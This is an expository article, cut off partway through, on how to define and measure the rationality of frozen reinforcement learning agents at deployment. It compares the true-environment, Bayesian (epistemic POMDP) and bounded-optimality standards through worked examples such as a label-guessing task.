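# Measuring the rationality of reinforcement learning agents at deployment: definitions, theory and what they can certify

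## Policies, optimal values and the move from training to deployment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to make decisions by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its environment returns a new situation and a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that its later actions bring in more reward. Researchers have used this method to train robots, game players, trading systems and the reasoning of large language models. Deployment means putting the agent to work after training stops, often in surroundings that differ from those it learned in. Rationality at deployment has a fairly exact meaning because reinforcement learning defines mathematically what the best action would have been.

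### States, actions and returns

Most of the theory describes a task as an episodic Markov decision process. An episode is one run of the task and lasts $H$ steps, where $H$ is called the horizon. At step $h$ the environment is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$. These probabilities are called the environment's dynamics, or its transition kernel. A separate distribution, $p_0$, gives the probability of each starting state. The process is "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action, so nothing earlier in the episode matters unless the state records it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, fits tasks that can finish early into the same scheme by using an absorbing state, which leads only back to itself and gives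 zero reward.

A policy, $\pi$, is the rule that maps the agent's observations to actions. It can be deterministic or assign probabilities to several actions, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Many authors shrink later rewards by a discount factor, partly to keep an infinite sum finite, but the undiscounted sum is enough when the horizon is fixed and known.

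Write $V_h^{\pi}(s)$ for the return that policy $\pi$ collects on average from state $s$ at step $h$ until the end. The optimal value $V_h^*(s)$ is the highest such number that any policy can reach. $Q_h^*(s,a)$ is the best expected return for an agent that first takes action $a$, good or bad, and acts optimally from then on. The two are tied together by the Bellman equation, given here in the finite-horizon form that Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, use:

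$$Q_h^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{h+1}^*(s'), \qquad V_h^*(s) = \max_a Q_h^*(s,a), \qquad V_{H+1}^*(s) = 0.$$

The optimal value of an action is its immediate reward plus the average optimal value of the states it may lead to, and the optimal value of a state is that of its best action. After the last step, the value is zero because no reward remains. The calculation starts from this zero and works backward, giving the values at step $H$, then at step $H-1$, and so on to the first step. An action is optimal at a state if no other action there has a higher $Q^*$.

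$Q^*$ is calculated assuming optimal play after the action in question, so a mistake has a lower $Q^*$ than the best action only if later actions cannot make up for it. For example, a robot in a corridor is one step from a door that gives a reward of 1 on arrival. With three steps left, $Q^*$ is 1 for both directions, because a robot that steps away from the door still has time to take two steps back. With two steps left, stepping away has a $Q^*$ of 0. The values carry the index $h$ because they depend on the time left, even for the same state and action.

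All of this assumes that someone knows the rewards and the dynamics and can do the calculations. Exact calculation is routine for a small task, but it becomes infeasible when a state combines many variables, because the number of states grows too quickly. Practical algorithms therefore often have the agent keep its own estimate of $Q^*$, called the learned values, usually in a neural network. An agent that always takes the action with the highest learned value is choosing the best action according to its estimate, but that action can still be bad if the estimate is wrong.

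### Regret

A return of 40 could be excellent or dismal, depending on what was achievable. Regret supplies the comparison. The regret of a policy from a starting state is

$$V_1^*(s_1) - V_1^{\pi}(s_1),$$

the best achievable expected return minus the one the policy gets. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the policy does as well as any policy could from that start.

Theorists mostly apply regret to agents that are still learning. They let the policy change from episode to episode and add up the regret of all $K$ episodes. Zhou and colleagues prove that for their algorithm, in an environment with $S$ states, $A$ actions and at most 1 unit of total reward per episode, this sum is with high probability at most of order $\sqrt{SAK} + S^8A^3$, leaving out logarithmic factors. Divided by $K$, that tends to zero, so the agent's average performance approaches the optimum. (Eventually.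 With ten states and three actions the second term is already 2.7 billion, and since regret cannot exceed 1 per episode, the bound has no content until billions of episodes have gone by.)

The guarantee applies to an agent that keeps learning in the environment where its regret accumulates, not to a policy that has stopped learning. If such a policy has an expected regret of 0.2 per episode, its total expected regret is 200 after a thousand episodes and 400 after two thousand.

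### What changes at deployment

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons to stop learning at deployment. First, deep reinforcement learning often needs too much experience and makes too many dangerous mistakes to learn from scratch in the real world, so engineers train in simulation or on recorded data first. Second, in high-stakes uses someone will want to verify or audit the policy, which is expensive and would have to be repeated after every update. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) adds that adapting during deployment can take too many resources. Even an agent that will keep learning has to perform tolerably well when it is first deployed.

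The policy is frozen at deployment, but the environment may differ from the one used in training. Kirk and colleagues describe the possible differences using a context, a hidden or visible setting that stays fixed during an episode and determines what kind of episode it is. For a self-driving car, the context includes the city, which changes the starting states; the road surface, which changes the dynamics; the destination, which changes the reward; and the weather and light, which change what the cameras record. In medicine, each patient is a new context because patients react differently to the same treatment. Moving from a simulator to a real robot usually changes the dynamics and observations but not the reward.

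Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, mark deployment quantities with a dagger, so the training starting distribution $p_0$ and dynamics $p$ become $p_0^{\dagger}$ and $p^{\dagger}$ at deployment. The optimal value function generally changes too, from $Q^*$ to $Q^{*,\dagger}$, so an agent that had learned the training values perfectly could still choose badly. The paper also allows the reward to shift by up to a fixed amount for each state and action. The best action may then change even though every state looks as it did in training, and a frozen policy that receives no sign of the change will keep acting as before.

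A change in starting states or dynamics has a more visible effect because it takes the policy to states it did not encounter in training. New starting states do this immediately, while changed dynamics do it gradually, as each action leads somewhere slightly different and the next action, chosen from there, leads further off. Qian and colleagues assume that each step adds at most a fixed amount to the distance between the states visited in training and those visited in deployment, so the permitted drift grows with the length of the episode. As a rough illustration, if every step carries an independent 1% chance of leaving the states seen in training, an episode of 100 steps leaves them at some point with probability 63%. A neural network's behaviour in unfamiliar states depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

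Training and deployment can differ even when the rules of the environment stay the same. In Procgen, a widely used set of video games with automatically generated levels, the usual protocol trains a policy on a random sample of 200 levels and tests it on the full range. The difference can also be more systematic. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained an agent on levels of CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, in which the coin was always at the far right end. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. Nothing in its training had distinguished getting the coin from going right. The failure was rarer when the coin's position varied more across the training levels.

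More variation in training does not always help a policy at deployment. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) tested its effect on 18 simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk. They trained policies with three common algorithms and five degrees of variation in the physics, from none to extensive, and then ran the frozen policies in simulators with altered mass, damping, motor strength, friction and limb length. In the harder of two test sets, the mass was 15 to 30% above or below normal. Some variation in training often helped all three algorithms. But policies whose training range included the test conditions did not consistently beat policies with a narrower range, and on a task called finger-spin, policies trained with narrow variation did well on physics outside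 their training range. Training on conditions like those of deployment evidently does not guarantee that a policy will act well in them. The transfer figures come from the best of several training runs, so a typical run may do worse.

These experiments report returns, but a drop in return does not by itself show that the policy is further from optimal. A heavier body may be unable to walk as fast under any policy, in which case $V^{*,\dagger}$ has fallen too and the policy may be as close to optimal as before. The same problem affects the generalisation gap, which the literature often reports and which is the return in training environments minus the return in test environments. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy acting at random is likely to have a gap of zero, since it performs equally badly in both.

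### A guessing task

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, built a simple task in which an agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and has to choose its label from ten options. A correct guess earns 0 and ends the episode. A wrong guess earns −1, and the agent tries again with the same picture, up to a limit of 20 tries. The researchers trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns a value for each action and picks the action with the highest value, on 10,000 pictures and then showed it new ones. On each new picture, it either named the right label immediately or named the same wrong label at every step.

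A smaller version is easy to work through by hand. There are three labels, A, B and C, and ten guesses, so $H = 10$. Suppose the true label is A and someone knows it. At the tenth step, guessing A earns 0, and guessing B or C earns −1 with nothing to follow. The optimal value at step 10 is therefore 0. At step 9 a guess of B is worth −1 plus the optimal value at step 10, which makes −1 again, and the same sum repeats all the way back to step 1. Doing this for each possible label gives the following values, the same at every step while the episode is still running:

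| True label | $Q^*$ of guessing A | $Q^*$ of guessing B | $Q^*$ of guessing C | $V^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

$Q^*$ gives each wrong guess a value of exactly −1, because someone who knows the label would guess correctly on the next try. But a policy that gave a wrong label all ten times would have a return of −10 and a regret of 10.

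If the agent doesn't know the label and has learned from only a limited set of pictures, its evidence about a new picture might support label A with probability 0.7, B with 0.2 and C with 0.1. Each row of the table is then a different environment the agent might be in, and no guess is best in all three. The task is formally fully observable, because the picture determines the label, but the agent's limited training leaves it unable to tell which label is correct. Ghosh and colleagues call this implicit partial observability.

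### Irrational or ignorant

Suppose the true label is B and the agent first guesses A. By the table, this guess loses a point, even though A was the most probable label given the agent's evidence. If the agent guesses A again after the −1 has ruled it out, a shortage of training pictures no longer excuses the mistake. A lack of memory might excuse it, because a policy that receives only the picture, and not its earlier guesses, has exactly the same input at the second step as at the first.

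An opening guess of C is harder to interpret. The agent may have had the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 available and used them badly, or its training may have left it wrongly confident that C was likely. An outside observer sees only the guess and the score, which are the same in both cases.

People have this difficulty with one another. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) asked volunteers to explain why a simulated agent had gone to one shop and not another. The candidate explanations included not knowing that a shop was open, falsely believing that one was open, and liking one better. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) makes the general point that we can't infer what an agent wants from what it does without some knowledge of how it plans. The survey *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023) accordingly separates agents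 that only look irrational, for instance because the observer doesn't know their goals, from agents whose behaviour is suboptimal whatever the goal.

Observers of a reinforcement learning agent have an advantage because its designers wrote down the reward, which gives them a fixed standard for judging what the agent does. But the reward doesn't show what the agent's evidence supported or whether the policy used that evidence, and a policy can behave as though it had some other goal, as the CoinRun agent did. Researchers now study the same problem in language models. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examines 3,194 decisions by one model in a grid world with known optimal actions, to find out whether its poor moves come from false beliefs about the state, unsuitable preferences, or a failure to act on adequate beliefs and preferences. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality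 on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) likewise separates having the wrong values from failing to act on the right ones. When a deployed agent acts badly, an outsider needs a way to tell whether it was irrational or only ignorant.

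## Three standards for calling a learned agent rational

The agent in the guessing task opened with A when the label was B. It lost a point, although A was the best guess its evidence allowed. Whether to call that guess rational depends on what it is compared with. An assessor can compare it with the best action in the actual environment, the best action given only the agent's evidence, or the best that any program running on the same machine could have done. All three standards have serious defenders. The same behaviour can be rational by one standard and irrational by another, and each standard requires the assessor to know different things.

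### The environment as it really is

Qian and colleagues judge an action by its optimal value in the true deployment environment, regardless of what the agent believed. The action with the highest value is perfectly rational, and any other falls short by the difference in value. They acknowledge that some economists call a person rational relative to her beliefs even when her actions are objectively poor, but they give two reasons for not doing so. First, training now uses so much data, and is so opaque, that working out what an agent was capable of could be intractable. Second, a measure of behaviour shows more directly how agents will affect the people who deal with them.

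Another advantage of the true-environment standard is that it counts failures caused by poor training. A car that skids on ice because its designers trained it only in warm places is as dangerous as one that was trained well but misuses its training. The designers chose the training data, so excusing the car's ignorance would excuse them too. The standard also puts agents with different training, memory and architecture on one scale.

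The paper's introduction describes rationality as maximising utility given accessible information, but its formal definition and theorems use the true deployment values, which the agent usually can't access. The paper also calls its perspective "local and immediate", meaning that it evaluates one move at a time and doesn't require a rational agent to anticipate the future. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because the optimal value of a move already accounts for everything that can follow it.

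Some of the loss this standard measures is unavoidable. In the three-label guessing task, even the best possible guesser with the agent's evidence loses 0.4 points per episode on average, so the loss alone doesn't show whether the agent was careless. The standard also counts a lucky guess as perfectly rational, such as an opening guess of C, the least likely label, when the correct label happens to be C.

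Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that a loss measured as distance from the optimum does not separate harmless shortfalls from harmful ones, since an agent can do much worse than the best possible policy and still leave everyone better off. They propose comparing the agent's performance with the value people would get if nobody deployed it. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves people below that value, but this is hardly a catastrophe, so they add a second reference value to measure how bad a harmful outcome is. Their objection doesn't make the true-environment standard wrong, but it means that the size of a loss under that standard does not reliably show whether an agent is safe.

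To apply the standard, an assessor needs the optimal values of the deployment environment, or at least a good bound on them, but does not need access to the agent's internals.

### What the agent could know

Classical, or perfect, rationality is a less strict standard. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) defines a perfectly rational agent as one that acts at every instant to maximise its expected utility, given the information it has acquired. The expectation is based on the agent's own beliefs, so the agent does not have to be omniscient.

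Ghosh and colleagues made this precise for a policy trained on limited experience. They start with a prior $P(M)$, a probability for each environment $M$ the agent might face. They update it on the training evidence $D$ to get a posterior $P(M \mid D)$, which gives high probability to environments that fit what the agent saw. They then define a new decision problem, the epistemic POMDP. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, the agent doesn't see the whole state. "Epistemic" means that the hidden part is something the agent doesn't know about the world. Each episode begins with an environment drawn at random from the posterior, and the agent acts in that environment until the episode ends. It sees the ordinary state but never learns directly which environment it is in.

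Their Proposition 5.1 connects this imaginary problem to deployment. If $J_M(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in environment $M$, and the true environment really does come from the prior, then

$$J_{\text{epistemic POMDP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M)}\left[\,J_M(\pi) \mid D\,\right].$$

The left side is the policy's return in the epistemic POMDP, and the right side is its expected return at deployment given the evidence. The proof is short because both sides average the same returns with the same posterior weights. The best policy for the epistemic POMDP is therefore the Bayes-optimal policy, which has the highest expected return achievable with that evidence. If the prior is badly wrong, the equation gives no information about the real world.

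### Memory, randomness and peeking through windows

The three-label example, with ten guesses and probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for A, B and C, shows what this standard requires of a policy.

A policy that always guesses the most likely label, A, scores 0 if the label is A and −10 otherwise, so its expected return is $0.3 \times (-10) = -3$. A policy that eliminates wrong labels guesses A, then B, then C. It makes one mistake if the label is B and two if it is C, so its expected return is $0.2 \times (-1) + 0.1 \times (-2) = -0.4$. Ghosh and colleagues prove that trying the labels in order of probability is Bayes-optimal in this kind of task. Someone who knew the label would score 0, so not knowing it lowers the best expected return by 0.4.

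Elimination requires memory, and a policy without it does best by randomising. If it names the correct label $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$ at each step, it needs $1/\pi(y)$ guesses on average. Minimising the expected number of guesses, $\sum_y p(y)/\pi(y)$, gives probabilities proportional to the square roots of the label probabilities, which here are about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. (This is exactly optimal only when there is no limit on the number of guesses, but a limit of ten changes little.)

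| Policy | Return if A | Return if B | Return if C | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses A | 0 | −10 | −10 | −3 |
| Guesses uniformly at random | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Guesses at random by the square-root rule | −0.9 | −2.5 | −3.6 | −1.5 |
| Works by elimination | 0 | −1 | −2 | −0.4 |
| Knows the label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guessing at random does better than always guessing A, the most probable label, even though there is a 70% chance that the real environment is one where always guessing A is perfect. Ghosh and colleagues show that a policy can be optimal in nearly every environment the evidence leaves possible and still be a bad choice. Suppose there is a 99% chance that an action earns 1 per step and a 1% chance that the environment is one where it loses 100. The action is almost certainly optimal, but its expected reward is −0.01.

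The Bayes-optimal policy can even take actions that are wrong in every possible environment. Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can peek through the enclosure windows, which finds the otters 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where they are. In each training zoo the map works better, because the robot has learned to read it. In a new zoo the robot may misread the map. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it should peek. The true-environment standard still counts peeking as a mistake in every zoo, because each zoo has an accurate map and following it correctly would always be better.

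The formal version has two equally likely environments and three actions. Staying put earns 0. One switch earns 1 in the first environment and −2 in the second, and the other switch does the reverse. Each switch has an expected reward of −0.5, so a policy without memory should always stay, even though staying is not the best action in either environment. But an agent that could see and remember its rewards would do better to try a switch once and then use the right one for the rest of the episode, provided at least one step remained after the first try.

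Adding randomness at every step can work less well than adding it only where the agent is uncertain. Ghosh and colleagues describe a tree of left and right turns with the goal at either the far left or the far right end. The best policy without memory tosses a coin at the top and then keeps going in the same direction, so it reaches the goal half the time. If the policy also has a 10% chance of turning the other way at each of nine later levels, its success rate drops to about 19%.

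### The experiments of 2021 and what came after

Ghosh and colleagues first tested the idea on the clothing pictures, comparing their deep Q-network, which repeats its wrong guesses, with two alternatives. One made the network's first guess and then guessed at random, and the other worked by elimination, using a classifier trained on the same pictures. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but the deep Q-network did worst on new ones. Ghosh and colleagues point out that other algorithms can fail the same way, because any method that treats the task as an ordinary, fully observed decision process will look for a deterministic policy without memory.

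Their larger experiment used four Procgen games in which earlier work had found a big difference between training and test scores. Nobody can calculate the posterior over whole video games, so they approximated it with an algorithm called LEEP. It trains four policies, each on its own random resample of the 200 training levels, and penalises each policy for differing from a combined policy. The combined policy takes each action's highest probability among the four and rescales these values to sum to one, so it can still choose an action that only one policy favours.

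Over five training runs per game, LEEP scored higher than PPO, a standard learning algorithm, on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same on new levels of BigFish. With only 50 training mazes, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training and ended below that of a random policy. LEEP avoided this. Four unlinked policies did better than PPO but not as well as LEEP, so LEEP's advantage did not come only from having several policies.

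The Procgen experiments used the epistemic POMDP to guide training, and their results are good evidence that taking ignorance into account during training helps. They don't measure how rational the resulting policies were, because four resamples only crudely approximate a posterior, as the authors acknowledge, and nobody knows what a Bayes-optimal player would have scored.

Since then, researchers have given frozen policies memory on a large scale. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys models whose parameters stay fixed at deployment but whose input includes a record of earlier actions and rewards. In algorithm distillation, for instance, researchers train a model on the complete histories of another learning algorithm, including its mistakes and improvements, so that the model reproduces the improvement from its own history. Such a model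 could in principle work by elimination without changing its weights. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies the epistemic POMDP to agents that learn from recorded data. It argues that when an agent will keep adapting after training, the training should leave it with memory, a willingness to try uncertain actions, and the ability to correct itself.

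This makes lack of memory a weaker excuse than it was in 2021. It also makes assessment harder, because the assessor has to keep track of the evidence the agent gains during the episode. Run and Ding point out that the epistemic POMDP assumes the environment stays the same throughout an episode. If it changes halfway, part of the agent's record is out of date, and the agent has to work out which part. They conclude that a good average return on new tasks is not enough to show that an agent can adapt to such changes.

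### Axioms for rational agents

The usual argument that a rational agent should average over environments comes from decision theory, which derives the averaging from requirements on preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* lists one standard set of requirements for gambles with known probabilities. The preferences must rank all gambles without cycles. If P is at least as good as Q and Q is at least as good as R, some mixture of P and R must be exactly as good as Q. The independence axiom adds that if P is at least as good as Q, mixing each with the same chance of a third gamble must not reverse the order. Anyone whose preferences meet these conditions acts as if maximising the expectation of some utility.

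Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, extend this approach to agents that act over time in an unknown environment. They treat the choice of a policy for the agent's whole life as a single decision. The reward is given, so the axioms have to supply only the probabilities. Their earlier paper, *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2011), uses "rational" to mean internally consistent, and deduces from its axioms that some probabilities explain all the agent's preferences as maximising expected value. The related *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) expresses this result as a positive linear functional. In a finite case, the agent values a set of possible rewards by multiplying each one by a non-negative weight and adding the products. The weights become probabilities when they are rescaled to sum to one.

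Under the strictest version of the 2015 axioms, the agent must be Bayesian. It must have fixed prior weights for the possible environments and choose the policy with the highest weighted average return. Sunehag and Hutter consider this appropriate only for an agent that can plan its entire life in advance. For one that has to decide step by step with a shorter planning horizon, they loosen the axioms to permit optimism, which means choosing the policy that looks best under the most favourable hypothesis still in play:

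$$\pi^{\text{optimist}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \max_{\nu} V_{\nu}^{\pi},$$

where $\nu$ ranges over the hypotheses and $V_{\nu}^{\pi}$ is the policy's value if $\nu$ is true.

They illustrate what the two versions exclude with options whose returns are known only to lie within a range. One option returns between 0 and 0.3, and another between 0.7 and 0.8. Some algorithms choose the most uncertain option during phases of pure exploration, so they would take the first even though its best case is worse than the second's worst case. Both versions of the axioms rule this out. Suppose a third option returns between 0.2 and 0.85. An optimist may choose it because 0.85 is the highest possible return. A strict Bayesian who considers every value in each range equally likely may not, because the third option averages 0.525 and the second averages 0.75.

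Optimism is defensible because a strict Bayesian can stay ignorant forever. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, note that this can happen even with a finite number of deterministic environments that all have positive prior weight. For example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent gives the good case a probability of 1%. With a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the safe action has an expected value of 5, and trying the other one once and then keeping whichever is better has an expected value of about 4.56. The Bayesian therefore never tries it. If the good case is the true one, the agent always gets half the reward it could, even though each choice maximizes expected reward under its beliefs.

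Qian and colleagues object, correctly, that these axioms exclude many common algorithms, such as those that take a random action with some small probability $\varepsilon$. Such an agent's random mistakes would also count as irrational under their own measure, but that measure gives a degree of irrationality, whereas the axioms only sort agents into rational and irrational. The permission to be optimistic matters less for a frozen policy, since exploration helps only if there is time left to use what it reveals. Ghosh and colleagues observe that a single test episode favours policies that exploit what they already know.

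### Rational according to which prior?

All of this makes rationality relative to a prior, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much the choice of prior matters. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and maximises its expected reward under a prior over all of them. They prove that for any computable policy, however bad, there is a prior under which an agent like AIXI will follow that policy almost exactly.

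The construction adds an environment with a trap to an ordinary prior. This environment behaves just as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the chosen policy, but gives zero reward forever if the agent ever deviates. Suppose the agent gives the trap a probability of 99% and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Deviating is then worth at most about 0.01, so following the policy is better whenever its expected value is higher than that. Experience cannot correct the agent, because the trapped and ordinary environments produce identical observations while it follows the policy, and the probability of the trap never changes. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. They prove that, for an agent with a finite lifetime, every policy is uniquely optimal under some prior.

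An assessor who may choose any prior can therefore excuse any behaviour. That's a serious problem for the knowledge-relative standard, but there are several replies to it.

One option is to limit the possible environments. In the guessing task, only the label is unknown, so no prior over the labels can justify repeating a guess that has already failed. Justifying it would require adding an environment in which changing the guess leads to disaster, and an assessor who had specified the task beforehand could reject that addition. Under this standard, some behavior does count as irrational, but only because of how the assessor specified the task.

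One could also look for a neutral prior, such as one that gives more weight to environments with shorter descriptions. Leike and Hutter's result challenges this approach, because the length of a description depends on the programming language, and a sufficiently contrived language produces the dogmatic prior. Sunehag and Hutter accept that a prior can never be fully objective.

A third reply is to make the agent explore, so that the effect of a bad prior fades. In Thompson sampling, an agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then draws again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that the value of a variant of this method converges in mean to the optimal value, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still recommends Thompson sampling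 as a remedy for dogmatic priors. But the guarantee is about long-run behavior, so it doesn't cover a frozen policy judged on a single episode.

For assessing deployed agents, the most useful reply may be to change whose prior it is. Marklund and colleagues read the prior as the uncertainty of the designer, not of the agent. An assessor can write down such a prior, defend it and let others dispute it, without having to find anything like beliefs inside a neural network. If the deployment environments come from a known source, such as a level generator, their actual frequencies can do part of the work. The price is a change of question, from whether the agent used its beliefs well to whether its behaviour was the best available on evidence that the assessor has specified. (Whether trained agents really behave like Bayesians is a matter for consistency tests.)

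Under either reading, the assessor needs a list of possible environments, a weight for each, and an account of the evidence the agent had from training and from the episode so far. The assessor must then solve the resulting problem, and Ghosh and colleagues note that finding the exact Bayes-optimal policy is intractable in all but the simplest cases.

Some researchers avoid weights by judging a policy on the worst environment in the set. In the three-label example, elimination in a fixed order makes two mistakes in the worst case. If the agent first shuffles the order at random, it makes one mistake on average whatever the label is, so shuffling is better by a worst-case standard. But shuffling ignores the information that A is likely, and the expected return falls from −0.4 to −1. This kind of caution is common in practice. Ni and colleagues describe pessimism about actions missing from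 the data as the dominant principle in learning from recorded experience. Caution can also leave an agent with nothing to do. Sunehag and Hutter discuss a case in which one of two actions leads to permanent bliss and the other to permanent misery, and the agent can't tell which is which, so an agent that rules out every action that might be disastrous can take neither.

### What the machine could compute

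Knowing enough to find the best action is not the same as being able to find it in time. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, gave the example of a bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from things the bettor already knows, so the theory requires the bettor to calculate it, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. Herbert Simon had already proposed replacing the ideal of economics with behaviour that fits the information and computing power that real organisms have, and he introduced the term "bounded rationality". (Qian and colleagues apply the term to any agent that sometimes fails to take the best action, which is broader.)

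Russell and Subramanian made the idea precise for machines. They first rejected two alternatives. In the first, a program is "calculatively rational", meaning it eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it started thinking, but such a chess program may take $10^{50}$ times too long. In the second, a program chooses the best way to think before making each decision, but that choice also takes time and is often harder than the original decision.

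Their own proposal is bounded optimality. A machine $M$ can run some finite set of programs, $\mathcal{L}_M$. Each program, running on that machine at that machine's speed, behaves in a certain way in the task environment $E$ and so obtains some value $V(l, M, E)$. The agent is bounded-optimal if its program is

$$l^* = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, E).$$

This standard compares whole programs rather than single actions, because designers control the program, and the best program may make quick, slightly wrong decisions in some situations to save time for others. By definition, the standard requires only what some program on the machine can do. Computational rationality, a related line of research in cognitive science, similarly explains human behaviour as the best that a mind with particular limits could manage.

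Bounded optimality lets an assessor judge the excuse about memory more precisely. Suppose a policy sees only the picture and keeps guessing A. It can't work by elimination, so scoring below −0.4 is not a fault. But it could have randomised, and the square-root rule would have earned about −1.5 instead of −3. The policy is therefore not bounded-optimal if the machine can generate random numbers, but it is if the machine can run only deterministic programs without memory. The verdict depends on where the assessor draws the line between the machine, which is fixed, and the program, which could have been different. For a neural network this line is not obvious. The assessor might count the architecture as the machine and the weights as the program, but that means comparing the agent with the best possible setting of the weights, which perhaps no known training method can find.

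### Softmax choice

Many researchers describe a limited agent with a formula instead of a machine. In the softmax or Boltzmann model, the agent chooses better actions more often but not always:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}.$$

$\beta$ controls how strongly the agent favours higher-value actions. If one of two actions is worth 1 more than the other, the agent picks it 73% of the time when $\beta = 1$ and 95% of the time when $\beta = 3$. At $\beta = 0$ the agent chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches a perfect maximiser. $\beta$ can therefore look like a score for rationality.

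Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, justifies this formula with axioms that treat chance, the randomness of the environment, separately from choice, the randomness of the agent. For chance, he keeps the usual axioms of expected utility and requires plans to be consistent over time. For choice, he adds two conditions. Monotonicity requires that better actions get higher probability and that improving an option never lowers the value of a situation. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depend only on the difference in their values, not on what other actions are available. Let $\psi(d)$ be the ratio for a difference of $d$. With at least three actions, the ratio between the first and third is the product of the ratios between the first and second and between the second and third, so $\psi(d_1)\,\psi(d_2)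 = \psi(d_1 + d_2)$. The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, which gives the softmax formula.

An agent that usually takes the best action but acts at random with probability 0.1 fails the test. When it has two actions, it is 19 times as likely to choose the better one. Adding a third action that is better than both makes the original two equally likely. Thompson sampling also fails. In Pitis's example, adding a third option changes the ratio between the probabilities of the other two from 3 to 2.

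Independence is not always desirable, as Pitis himself stresses. Suppose a language model has eleven equally good answers to choose from, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. Softmax gives the paraphrases 91% of the probability between them and the one different answer 9%, although there are really only two things to say. Pitis also needs a stronger condition, which ties an action's probability to the value the agent would lose if that action disappeared. The result is that the agent values a situation at

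$$V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_a e^{\beta Q(s,a)},$$

which is more than the average value of its choices. With $\beta = 1$ and two actions worth 1 each, the situation is worth about 1.69. The extra 0.69 is a premium for being able to choose, and Pitis treats it as a design decision whether an agent should care about that. No reward in the environment corresponds to it, so the other standards would not count it.

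These axioms do not cover memory or computing time. The link to limited agents comes from other derivations, which penalise an agent for processing information. In *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, Wu and Sims (2026) use a penalty of this type. Their agent maximises its reward minus a penalty for how strongly its actions depend on the state, so it falls back on habitual actions unless responding to the state earns enough extra reward to outweigh the penalty. They ran it through sequences of 20 variants of two small grid worlds, Frozen Lake and Cliff Walking, with 100 episodes in each variant. A stronger penalty made performance drop less when the layout changed, but it also lowered the return the agent eventually reached. The drop may have been smaller partly because the agent had a lower return to begin with.

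$\beta$ is hard to use as a measure because no axiom determines its value and choices reveal only the product of $\beta$ and the scale of the rewards. An agent with $\beta = 2$ when rewards are in dollars has $\beta = 0.02$ when they are in cents. Comparing two agents by their $\beta$ makes sense only if both have the same reward in the same units.

The other problem is that an observer can't tell from softmax behaviour which limit produced it. The square-root rule from the guessing task is a softmax, with the logarithm of each label's probability as its value and $\beta = \tfrac{1}{2}$. An observer who saw guesses of A, B and C in proportions of 52, 28 and 20 could take them for the noisy choices of an agent that can't discriminate well, or for nearly the best that an agent without memory could do. To decide between the two, the assessor has to know what the agent remembers, whether it can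 randomise, and how much it can compute before it must act. Even with that knowledge, proving that an agent is bounded-optimal is harder than proving that it isn't, because it means showing that no other program the machine could run would do better, whereas a single better program is enough to disprove it.

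## Rational value risk and its relation to regret

Qian and colleagues quantify the true-environment standard in their Definitions 5 to 11, which begin with one action at one state and end with a comparison between deployment and training. The central measure is the regret of the deployed policy, written as a sum over its actions.

### From one action to a whole episode

Definition 5 concerns an action at state $s_h$, which the agent reaches at step $h$ of a deployment episode. Let

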